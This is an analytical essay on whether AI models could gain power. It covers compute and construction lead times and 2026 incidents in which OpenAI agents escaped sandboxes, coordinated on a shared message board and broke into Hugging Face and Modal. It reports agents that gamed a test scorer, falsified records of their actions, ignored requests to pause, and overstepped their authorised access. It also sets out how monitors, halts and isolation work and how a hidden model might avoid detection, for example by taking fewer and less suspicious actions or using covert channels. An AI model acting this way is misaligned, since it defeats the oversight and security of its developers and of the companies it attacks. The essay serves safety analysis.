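Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives rough times for most of the stages. The table combines those 2025 estimates with more recent ones for on-site power and fitting out buildings. The times for designing a chip and processing wafers are typical industry figures.

| Stage | Typical time | How planning could shorten it |
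|---|---|---|
| Designing a new chip | Two years or more | Order an existing design |
| Processing the silicon wafers | Three to four months | Reserve factory space early |
| Packaging with memory, and testing | About ten weeks | Reserve packaging space and memory early |
| Constructing a data centre | One to two years, or two to three for the largest | Apply for permits before the money arrives |
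| Getting an air permit for on-site gas power | A year or more | Choose a state with quicker procedures |
| Getting a new gas turbine | First free places after 2030 | Buy another customer's place, or use engines or fuel cells |
| Fitting out the finished building | About five months | Assemble equipment in a factory first |
| Expanding a chip factory | About two years | Order the machine tools early |
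| Building a new chip factory | Four to five years | Apply for permits early |

A chip factory builds circuits on a silicon wafer layer by layer. A packaging plant then mounts the processors next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processors running. Epoch AI assumes that the chip is sold about ten weeks after the wafer is finished, and that packaging begins about eight weeks before the sale. Wafer processing and those ten weeks together take roughly half a year. Epoch AI estimates that buying tens of thousands of chips also takes about that long.

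The order takes longer if the factories are full. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, has about 90% of the world's capacity for the most advanced chips. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported in September that its leading-edge production and its packaging were both still in short supply, with Nvidia and Apple taking most of each. TSMC is expanding, and *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) describes industry talk of a monthly packaging output about twice what Epoch AI expects for the end of 2026. But the packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive. A model could argue for its order to be filled sooner, which would delay another customer's, but it couldn't speed up production by thinking.

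Buyers also have to wait after the hardware is delivered. Futurum (2026), a market research firm, surveyed 824 people who make decisions about data-centre chips. About 62% needed four months or more to get from buying a new cluster to its first output, and only 6% did it in under two months.

Good planning saves the most time by running stages in parallel. Suppose a permit takes 12 months, the building 12, the chips 6 and the fit-out 5. A company that completes these stages one after another waits 35 months. If it gets the permit before committing the money and orders the chips during construction, it waits 17 months from that commitment, even though each stage takes as long as before. Experienced developers already do much of this, so planning by a model would save less time than the example suggests.

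### Horinger and Colossus 2

A buyer with plenty of money and electricity can still fail to get enough chips. Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, runs one of the country's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) compares it with SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest by computing capacity. The power and cost figures below come from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* and *Colossus 2*.

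| | Horinger | Colossus 2 | Horinger's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity (H100-equivalents) | 81,000 | 1,112,000 | 7% |
| Power for computing | 170 MW | 946 MW | 18% |
| Capital cost | $6.4 billion | $35.8 billion | 18% |

Horinger has 18% of Colossus 2's power and investment but only 7% of its computing capacity, because Huawei gets about two-fifths as much computation from each watt and each dollar. The 90% range for the capacity estimate is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or 3–13% of Colossus 2's capacity.

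Huawei can't easily make up for weaker chips by installing more of them. US export controls limit its access to advanced manufacturing, and Somala and Bye (*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, 2026) expect it to produce about 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia. High-bandwidth memory is currently the tightest limit. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

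Satellite images show that data centres have replaced villages at Horinger, so getting permission to build was evidently not the problem there. Even so, the first building did not start running until 20 months after land clearing began.

A model inside an American lab could buy through the lab and avoid the export controls. If it acted for itself, though, suppliers would probably refuse to serve it once they knew it was the customer. Like Huawei, it would then be cut off from suppliers, but it wouldn't have Huawei's factories. It would also struggle to keep a large site secret. Cottier and Bye used satellite pictures of moving cooling fans and water vapour to work out which of Horinger's buildings were running.

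### Power and permission

Chips are easier to get in the United States, but electricity and permission are harder. Connecting a large data centre to the grid takes years, so many developers plan to generate their own power, mostly from gas. Axios reports 59 such sites with a combined capacity of about 90 gigawatts. Few are running yet. Holbrook, Boswall and Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, expect on-site plants to power about 3 gigawatts of US computing capacity by the end of 2026.

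A gas plant for a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $5 billion. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that the data centre can earn up to $100 billion a year from selling AI output. At that rate, the plant would pay for itself in about 20 days, so companies have a strong incentive to pay more to start sooner. One buyer took over another customer's place in the turbine queue for 16% more than the turbine's fixed price, or 46% more with all costs included. Such a place brings delivery within a couple of years instead of five, so even the richest companies still have to wait.

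Delays accumulated at Oracle's Project Jupiter, the New Mexico campus whose gas pipeline a state official rejected. The developer applied for permits for gas turbines in November 2025. After about 7,155 public comments, it withdrew the applications in April 2026 and switched to fuel cells, which pollute less. In August the state's supreme court halted the new permit proceeding, and in September the court refused to let it resume. The pipeline was also due to open in August, but Holbrook and colleagues expected the first gas in April or May 2027 and full supply in mid-2028. Each delay came from a different institution, so persuading one official would not have prevented them all.

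Workers are also scarce. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that US data-centre construction will be short 288,000 people in 2027. Moving mechanical and electrical work into factories cuts on-site labour by about 63%, but some of the remaining work requires rare skills. The US has only 10,200 boilermakers, who assemble the high-pressure parts of large gas plants.

Voters have begun to decide directly on data centres. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, reports that 41 local measures were on the ballot on 3 November 2026, 21 of them in Ohio, and that voters chose restrictions or bans in all but one. McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, counts 46 restrictive results out of 47 for the year up to mid-November, with four more votes due in December.

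These votes block particular places, and a developer can often go elsewhere. SpaceX's AI company put Colossus 2 in Tennessee and its gas turbines just across the border in Mississippi, where they could run for up to a year without an air permit. Some of the new bans also allow smaller sites. Four Ohio towns banned only data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. At Colossus 2's ratio of chips to power, 25 megawatts of computing would support about 29,000 H100-equivalents. That is small for a leading lab, but enough to run nearly 300,000 copies of a model at the ten copies per chip used earlier.

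### A year's wait at any thinking speed

Amdahl's law applies to building projects too, because faster thinking shortens only the planning. Suppose that planning a project takes p months at human speed and that construction takes a fixed 12 months. If planning becomes s times faster, then

total time = p ÷ s + 12

| Planning at human speed | Total at human speed | Total with tenfold speed | Total with hundredfold speed |
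|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 13 months | 12.1 months | 12.01 months |
| 6 months | 18 months | 12.6 months | 12.06 months |
| 24 months | 36 months | 14.4 months | 12.24 months |

If planning takes six months, thinking ten times faster shortens the project by 30%, and even infinitely fast thinking would shorten it by only a third. Faster thinking matters much more when the project includes two years of chip design, although real designers also have to wait for test chips to come back from the factory.

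During the 12 months of construction, the model in the earlier calculation, running on 10% of a large cluster, would do about 22 million worker-years of thinking. It could use some of that to look for a quicker construction method, and there is good evidence that one exists. Colossus 1 took 122 days to build, compared with about two years for a typical project of its size, partly because its builders brought in mobile gas turbines instead of waiting for the grid. If the model's construction crews could match that, a project with six months of planning at human speed would take about 4.6 months in total. A quicker construction method would save far more time than making the planning another ten times faster.

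Time also matters because a secret project can be discovered. If the chance of discovery is 5% each month, the project has a 40% chance of staying secret for 18 months, 52% for 12.6 months and 79% for 4.6 months. The monthly risk might well be higher for a construction site with hundreds of workers.

### Robots that build robots

Forethought, a research organisation, argued in 2025 that AI could greatly shorten the construction delay, and called the resulting growth an "industrial explosion". In the first phase, AI directs human workers. For example, a camera and an earpiece might let an inexperienced technician do a specialist's job, which would help with labour shortages. Forethought believed this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second phase, robots replace the workers and build more robots, along with the factories, mines and power plants that robots need.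 The stock of machines could then double about once a year with existing technology. The third phase is atomically precise manufacturing, in which tiny machines assemble products atom by atom and might copy themselves in days or weeks. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Forethought researchers Davidson and MacAskill, returns to these phases and discusses the case for weekly doubling.

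The growth compounds because each machine helps make more machines. Going from 100,000 robots to 100 million takes about ten doublings, or ten years at one doubling a year. Manufacturers usually become more efficient as they produce more, so later doublings could be faster. If the first doubling took a year and each later one took 20% less time than the one before, all ten would take about four and a half years, and the last would take seven weeks.

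Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches a similar figure for the second phase by another method. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, used US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and data on the equipment each one uses, to calculate how fast an economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made. Today there is little point in building factories faster than the workforce grows, because nobody would be available to staff them. That limit disappears once machines can do the work. Binder finds that, without any new technology, a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. If it reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months.

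Even on Binder's assumptions, today's economy would take several years to double for the first time, because it has few robots and few of the machine tools needed to make them. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. A new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China with an unlimited budget, and two years or more in most Western countries, though converting a car factory takes six to ten months. The world's current output of reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb, would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and perhaps 5 to 10 million. Their forecast assumes that people manage the expansion and excludes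 the effect of robots building robots, so it describes the start of an industrial explosion better than its later stages.

Shortages of raw materials seem unlikely to stop the growth early on. Binder notes that mining is only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in mining costs would slow growth only slightly. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold, and if the economy also stopped using coal and gas, it would double closer to every two years.

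Kevin Kelly's point that thinking can't replace experiments is a bigger problem for weekly doubling than for yearly doubling. Yearly doubling needs only known methods and robots that can carry them out, while weekly doubling needs manufacturing technology that nobody has built. Its inventors would have to test it, as biologists test a designed protein in a laboratory. A superintelligence might learn ten times as much from each test or robot it built. That would produce a large one-off jump in efficiency, after which improvement would again depend on how much it had built.

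Binder expects competition between governments to solve the problem of permission, because if one state bans the robots, another will take them and grow rich. Colossus 2's turbines are a small example of a developer turning to a more permissive government. But a willing host isn't enough if other countries control an essential supply. Horinger had its government's support and still lacked chips. A permissive government would also want to control the factories on its territory, so a model that relied on it would only have changed owners, unless it could first make itself too useful to refuse.

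The argument is therefore strongest when people choose to automate industry and a model later takes control of what they have built. It is much weaker for a hidden model building an industrial base by itself. An owner can disconnect a cluster in far less than the year that one doubling takes, and the early factories would be large, visible and dependent on human suppliers.

### Hardware that already exists

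A model that can't wait for construction could use existing machines, and renting is the simplest way to get them. Epoch AI puts the lead time for small amounts of rented compute at about zero, because cloud companies often provide hundreds or a few thousand chips within days. The current shortage makes that harder, but a thousand rented chips could still run 10,000 copies of a model. The provider can close the account as soon as a payment fails or an identity check turns up a problem.

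Breaking into other companies' servers, as agents under test at OpenAI did in July 2026, requires no payment, but the owners have even more reason to reclaim the machines. Faster ways of getting chips therefore provide less computation. A thousand stolen chips held for 30 days supply as much computation as 100,000 chips do in about seven hours. This could be enough to complete one valuable task, such as finding a safer place to run, but it would be far too little to replace the lab's cluster.

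Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 570,000 robotic arms, 16 million drones and 33 million wheeled robots in 2025. Most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners. Most robotic arms stay in one place and depend on people to bring them parts, and a drone soon needs a person or machine to recharge it. A model that gained control of these machines could do damage or interrupt production much more easily than it could use them to run a supply chain. Their owners could also switch many of them off by hand.

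The lab's own expansion may be the easiest source of new hardware. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest site has recently been growing about 3.3-fold a year. A model that kept its position inside a growing lab could gain a share of much more compute without ordering any chips. It would still depend on the lab for supplies and repairs. Caterpillar's gas engines, for example, need their first major overhaul after about 20,000 running hours, or roughly two and a half years, and some of the chips would fail well before then.

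## Isolated agents reach the internet and training moves offline, May to November 2026

Data centres take months to build, but a model with an internet connection can reach other people's computers in seconds. Before 2026 there was little evidence of what models would do with unintended internet access, apart from simulations and small cases such as ROME's cryptocurrency mining. In 2026, agents at OpenAI got out of their sandboxes, reached the internet and broke into other companies' systems. This came closer to an experiment on conversion than anything before it, though nobody had planned it as one.

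### From a note to an intrusion

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models it did not intend to release. In many of the training exercises, agents had no internet access and no way to contact each other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first unauthorised message to 12 May, when an agent used an internal service shared by many sandboxes to leave a note asking for a missing file. On 26 May an agent reached the internet. Agents that found a way out told others about it, and the shared service became an unofficial message board.

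OpenAI missed several chances to stop this. An internal team saw some of the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. By 4 July the agents were using the shared service so heavily that it broke down. The security team removed the exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. This wiped the message board, which the people leading the repair didn't know existed. The company then restarted its cybersecurity evaluations.

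On 8 July, the day the rebuilt service was ready, agents got back onto the internet and started a new board. OpenAI later invited outside researchers to examine what happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that more than 50 agents joined within a few hours. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 had taken part and sent each other over 70,000 messages and files.

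The agents soon searched other companies' computers for help with their tests. On 9 July one of them took control of a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform. On 10 July an agent obtained working credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and shared them on the board. Agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July, and a day later they had administrator-level access to several of its clusters. About 700 agents joined the attack. Between 13 and 19 July, agents also got back into OpenAI's internal networks and gained administrator access to a research cluster that supported the company's virtual machines.

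Hugging Face announced on 16 July that autonomous agents had attacked it, but OpenAI didn't yet know that the agents were its own. On 19 July, 54 days after an agent first reached the internet, an alert about unusual credential use led OpenAI to begin stopping the evaluations. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials it had found in its investigation, but Hugging Face had already cancelled them. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI realised only then that both companies were investigating the same incident.

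### What the agents gained

A conversion is complete when the model ends up with a resource that it keeps. The agents obtained several kinds of resource but had little time to use any of them.

| Resource | What the agents obtained | What limited its value |
|---|---|---|
| Outside servers | Access to dozens of Hugging Face servers and an application on Modal | Many agents' runs ended within days |
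| Credentials | Access to Hugging Face's databases, code, messaging and cloud accounts | Hugging Face detected the attack and cancelled credentials |
| Private data | A limited amount, including evaluation data that agents copied into a public dataset | Mainly of interest for passing the test |
| Other agents' effort | Help from about 1,200 agents with different tasks | It ended when OpenAI stopped the runs |
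| A research cluster at OpenAI | Administrator access and some cloud credentials | OpenAI began its investigation the same day |

Fortune (2026) reports that the agents also broke into four other services. But none of the published accounts describes them making money, buying hardware or setting up a base that outlasted the evaluation. The closest thing to a base was the application on Modal, which agents kept using to reach the internet.

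The agents could have gained much wider influence through Hugging Face. Developers at many companies download models and software from it, so an altered file might have reached many of them. Dubach notes that Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes in the software it shipped, though this doesn't prove that the agents couldn't have made any.

The attack needed little compute. At ten copies per chip, as in the earlier calculation, 1,200 agents would occupy 120 chips. The real number was probably higher because these agents ran a large model and reasoned at great length, but even at one chip each they would have used only 0.12% of a million-chip cluster. That small share was enough once a connection existed, which fits the view that links to the outside are scarcer than thinking.

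Wijk and colleagues judge, though, that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even in a very long run. Some agents ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances at their tasks to get information for the rest. OpenAI had meant these agents to work separately, but by sharing discoveries they turned many separate runs into something like one large project.

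### An attempt to pass a test

The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some tasks may have no solution. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the July board. Most of the activity came from an unreleased model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and its agents rarely gave up.

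Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the hidden codes without doing the tasks. They had also read about the test online and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained each code, so they looked for a way to fool it. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. Many agents already had the answers they needed, and days of further effort did not improve their scores. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". It was somewhat cautious as it mapped out what it could do.

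Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter had worried about this sort of mistake in their sealed-room agent, but the OpenAI agents' room wasn't sealed.

### Agents with and without a plan for power

The incident gives a rough lower limit on the access that a model planning to gain power could obtain in similar conditions, since such a model would have the same skills and connections, and also a reason to keep what it found. It is much weaker evidence about the later steps. As far as anyone has reported, the agents never tried to turn servers into income or credentials into a lasting position, so the fact that they made no money doesn't show that they tried and failed.

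Some of their behaviour did resemble gathering resources for general use. OpenAI found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and collected access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group. A hard problem and a belief that more access would help with it were enough to lead agents to do this, even without a plan to gain power.

A model with a plan might also be able to recruit agents that don't have their own. Of 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with it. Another agent had stopped because it recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised. It resumed after a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which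 it treated as permission although the sender had no authority to give it.

But the agents got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause. Some refused to take part, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. When one agent suggested emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another rejected the idea as manipulation of a real person. A model trying to build a reliable workforce from copies like these would have to deal with the ones that refuse or sabotage the plan.

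The agents also put little effort into hiding from people. At least a fifth of those examined showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small successful falsifications. But in the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents were always trying to deceive the automated scorer, and their written reasoning often openly described what they were doing.

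A model avoiding human attention couldn't send 70,000 messages or crash a service that other people depended on, so it would probably work with fewer copies and more slowly. Anyone generalizing from this incident may therefore overestimate how fast such a model could get this far and underestimate how long it could stay hidden.

The agents were also limited by how long their runs lasted. By the morning of 12 July, all the central coordinators' runs had ended, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. The message board partly made up for this, since new agents could read what earlier ones had learned. A plan for lasting power would need a similar record that the developer couldn't wipe, or at least a way to keep starting new agents.

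### Other agents that reached the outside

In another OpenAI case, a small piece of output had a lasting effect. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model built to work on its own for very long periods. Staff gave it a public challenge to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to report its results only on the company's internal chat. The model spent an hour getting around the sandbox's restrictions, where earlier models had given up, and posted its method on the challenge's public page, as the challenge's rules asked.

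OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record-breaking entries cite the method, including one that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 submitted when another company tested it on the challenge. OpenAI's model hadn't gained any money or hardware, and the disclosure did little harm. But people outside the lab wanted the idea, and OpenAI couldn't take it back. Sharing a useful idea is a much easier way to have a lasting effect than keeping control of a server.

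OpenAI paused access to the long-running model, built new tests from the failures it had seen, and added a monitor that examines whole sessions. A monitor that looks at one action at a time can miss a series of harmless-looking steps that together break a rule. The company then restored limited access and reported no further serious attempts to get around the safeguards.

TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) describes several more cases. In June, an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government health statistics website. OpenAI notified the authorities only in September, and said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen individual patients' records. Other OpenAI agents used developers' keys to get data from the US Census Bureau, and one published a researcher's access token while trying to cheat on a mathematical task. Anthropic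 has acknowledged that its agents escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations.

These agents all seem to have been looking for an answer, a file or a better score rather than trying to establish themselves outside the lab. Most of what they took was information, which is easy to move and immediately useful. Money and hardware take many more steps to become useful, so an agent working on a short task has little reason to pursue them.

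On 20 September an internal research model at OpenAI used an unintended internet connection to ask an outside chatbot for help with a research question. The connection was limited, and the model got very little from it. But OpenAI had already spent two months strengthening its defences, and an automatic shutdown failed. OpenAI stopped training, evaluating and running its most capable models with tools until 1 October. It also abandoned that model's training and planned to start a new run.

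### Moving training offline

OpenAI had already paused some work after the July intrusion. It stopped its leading models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then reviewed each type of job before letting it resume. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) also reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, with the largest planned run still on hold.

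OpenAI then separated jobs from each other more strictly, so that an agent that takes over one sandbox has less to exploit. It also separated the more dangerous jobs from the internet and the rest of the internal network. These changes were meant to stop an agent from escaping by breaking into a single job or supporting service. OpenAI removed some shared services and had its own models continually attack the new boundaries.

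Monitoring became much more extensive. Detectors now examine a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which review the model's actions, its written reasoning and the session as a whole. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.

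The company estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. If half of a million-chip cluster were running monitored inference, the monitors would need about 100,000 chips. By the earlier estimates, those chips would rent for about $2.2 billion a year and supply 60,000 worker-years of thinking a day. A large cluster therefore gives the defenders a lot of thinking too, provided they still control the chips the monitors run on.

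On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for safety documentation before any reinforcement-learning run on a leading model continues. On 23 October the company announced that it would train such models without internet access. The models still practise searching and browsing, but on a large stored collection of web pages. According to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it will no longer train its AI models on the…* (2026), Anthropic had begun to restrict its newest models' access to the live internet about two weeks earlier. Anthropic had also been blocking outbound traffic from its clusters by default since August.

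With a stored copy of the web, the model can read about banks, suppliers and people, but it can't act on the world by opening an account or sending anyone a message. The information also goes out of date, and a plan that depends on somebody's reply can't be completed. David Chalmers had wanted to restrict what flows into a simulated world as well as what flows out, but offline training restricts only what flows out.

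Although training is offline for the model, the buildings still have some outside connections. OpenAI needs them to collect performance measurements, keep logs and manage sign-ins, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”* (2026), a Chinese news report. To test the barriers around these connections, the company built a copy of the environment and gave agents complete control of a machine inside it, along with source code and documentation. For the test, it assumed that the sandbox and the monitors had already failed. In at least one run, an agent still reached an outside address.

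OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* also reports that its testing agents established communication between isolated tasks. Such communication uses covert channels of the kind Lampson described in 1973, which are harder to block than an internet connection.

### Half an hour and 35 seconds

Isolation can give people or automated systems time to intervene, but they have to use it. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, the company expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Model output also stops if the system itself breaks down.

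The Hugging Face attack gives some idea of how much agents can do in these intervals. Dubach cites a count of about 17,600 recovered agent actions over roughly four and a half days:

17,600 ÷ (4.5 × 24 × 60) ≈ 2.7 actions a minute

The agents also sent each other about nine messages a minute on the board. The last column of the table is based on 1,200 copies thinking at five times human speed, as in the earlier calculation. The final row covers the run of 20 September, which OpenAI took nearly three hours to stop.

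| Interval | Length | Actions in the attack | Messages between agents | Hours of human-speed thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A halt takes effect | 35 seconds | 1 or 2 | 5 | 58 |
| An alert goes out | 30 minutes | 80 | 280 | 3,000 |
| Alert, staff check and halt | About an hour | 160 | 570 | 6,100 |
| The run of 20 September | 168 minutes | 460 | 1,600 | 16,800 |

These are averages, and the pace was faster at the peak. Even so, an hour is short compared with the time the agents needed. They took more than a day to get from working credentials to running commands on Hugging Face's servers, and up to 13 hours more to gain administrator access to several clusters. A response that worked as planned would very likely have interrupted them. A large model's weights would also be safe, because a cap of 100 gigabytes a day would let only 0.4% of a one-terabyte file leave in an hour.

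But some actions need only one message. At the same cap, the model could send about 13,500 messages of 500 words in 35 seconds. Control Room can't recall them, or stop a program that the model has started on someone else's computer. A fast halt therefore protects well against long campaigns but only weakly against a single well-prepared step.

The clock also starts only when a monitor picks something up. In the Hugging Face case the agents had 54 days, and cutting the halt time from 35 seconds to zero would have made no difference. What matters is how likely each action is to trigger a response. If the chances are independent, then

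average number of actions before detection = 1 ÷ chance of detection per action

Suppose a monitor catches one unauthorised action in a thousand. At 2.7 actions a minute, the agents would be caught after about six hours on average. An agent that takes one action an hour would last about six weeks, but it would still complete only a thousand actions on average. To achieve more before it is caught, a model has to make each action less suspicious or find a plan that needs fewer of them, and a lot of thinking inside the cluster could help with both.

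OpenAI believes its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is probably somewhat optimistic, because the company had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident. The monitors also depend partly on models' written reasoning. The July agents wrote openly about their attack, but a model that expected someone to read its reasoning might not.

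### Connections that offline training leaves open

If offline training works as intended, it closes the routes to money described earlier, except for influence over the lab's own spending, which only requires people to read the model's output. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment, and the isolation is strictest for research.

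| Remaining connection | What passes through it | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Support services | Measurements, logs and sign-ins | Strict limits on which connections a job can use |
| Researchers reading results | Scores, transcripts, ideas and code | The researchers' own judgement |
| Internal deployment | Code changes, advice and messages to staff | Alignment tests and close monitoring |
| Released products | Answers and actions for users, often on the live internet | Tests before release, filters and monitoring |

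Internal deployment is probably the most useful of these to a model with a plan. Internal agents need access to the company's code and documents, and staff expect to act on their output. Researchers reading the results of an offline run have less contact with the model, but they still look for good ideas. If the long-running model had shared its training method only in the internal chat, as instructed, staff might well have published it themselves.

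A model trained offline is eventually used outside that environment, and it keeps what it learned there. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model in the July incident and found that attempts to inspect networks and look for hidden files had become more common as the run went on. Training had rewarded this behaviour. A sealed environment keeps such attempts from doing damage during training, but the model can still learn to make them, and it may have a live connection once deployed.

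OpenAI is therefore also trying to change what models learn. It rewards them for recognising that a task is broken and for stopping safely, and trains them to distrust instructions from agents without authority. This training might have prevented much of the July activity, in which the agents worked on impossible tasks and followed one another's orders. It would be less reassuring for a model that had learned to behave well only while watched.

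### Did isolation fail?

Some people conclude from the events of 2026 that nobody can isolate a capable model. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the July sandbox, but agents escaped through unknown flaws. They regained internet access the day the company finished its repairs. The September model escaped after a much larger effort to strengthen security, and agents in the October tests still found new routes.

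The opposing argument is that OpenAI had applied isolation loosely. It let sandboxes share a service that could reach the internet. Staff saw warning signs in May and June but let the work continue. The company already monitored most of its internal coding agents, but its reasoning monitors didn't run on these evaluations. It had also left out the instructions and controls that accompany its public products. In later tests, adding ChatGPT's standard instructions and software could make agents over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. That might have cut 700 attackers to about seven, though seven could still have been enough if one found a way in and told the others.

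Loose practice explains the length and scale of the July incident much better than it explains the first escape. The agents escaped through skill, but they stayed out for 54 days because nobody connected the warnings. In September, with monitoring in place, OpenAI ended the unauthorised access in under three hours even though the automatic shutdown failed. The two incidents aren't fully comparable, since a single model looking for an answer is easier to stop than a group of 1,200. Still, the comparison suggests that tighter control can greatly reduce what agents gain from an escape, even if it can't prevent every one.

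The October tests also gave agents a large advantage by starting them with control of a machine and assuming that the monitors had failed. A real model would first have to gain that control without anyone noticing. The company can now close the routes those tests uncovered. This approach works only as long as testing finds flaws faster than new models and software introduce them, and there is too little experience to say whether it will.

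Complete disconnection would remove more routes, but the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler doubts that it would be worthwhile for a company acting alone. Ammon News quotes him as saying that research teams would practically have to live inside data centres "in Iowa or wherever else around the world". Labs may overestimate how hard isolation is, since staff at leading labs called offline training nearly infeasible shortly before OpenAI adopted a version of it. But OpenAI avoided much of the difficulty Adler describes by keeping the connections that its staff and systems need. A lab that closed those too would fall behind competitors that kept theirs open, and would get much less use from its models.

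## What models achieved by computation alone, July to November 2026

A model on a fully disconnected cluster could still work on problems, but how much it achieved would depend on which answers it could check. A computer can check by itself whether a proof is valid, a program runs faster or an attack on a cipher works. To find out whether a new protein, drug or material works, somebody has to make and test it. Checking a forecast about people or markets requires waiting to see what happens.

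Kelly's objection to thinkism, that thinking can't replace experiments, is weakest for problems whose solutions a computer can check. Models solved many famous problems of this kind in the second half of 2026. No model did so in isolation, so the table lists what each solution drew on and what people contributed.

| Result | Time and cost | What the model drew on | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
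| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | 41 days from the first advance to the last; compute undisclosed | Published number theory and a library of formal mathematics | A number theorist chose the approach |
| Proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture | Third day of a run | Earlier proofs about related problems | A startup built the research system and chose the problem |
| Origin of the elliptic-curve seeds | Under half an hour | Published seeds and a standard random number generator | An employee posed the question and others checked the answer |
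| Attack on HAWK | 60 hours, about $100,000 | The published design | One researcher directed and verified the work |

### Proofs

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function used to estimate how often prime numbers occur. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Reading it at ten seconds a line would take a person about 24 working years. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent checkers had accepted it.

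Grey Enlightenment's blog post *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out that Alpöge has not disclosed how much computing power went into the proof. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) recalls a scenario from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in which an AI asked to prove the hypothesis turns the solar system into computing hardware to do it.

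Alpöge describes how he and Claude divided the work in an account quoted at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He was trying to combine two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the matching situation in the real problem. Claude then produced tens of steps that astonished Alpöge, who said it "far outpaced me near the finish line". The argument derives from a method that the mathematician Stepanov used on an easier version of the problem. The code also relies on Mathlib, a large library of formal mathematics that people had spent years building.

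Some of the material may have been very recent. Alpöge's timeline of the advances runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a result, to 16 November. A model cut off from the world in September would have had Stepanov's method and most of Mathlib, but would have had to rediscover anything it needed from OpenAI's result.

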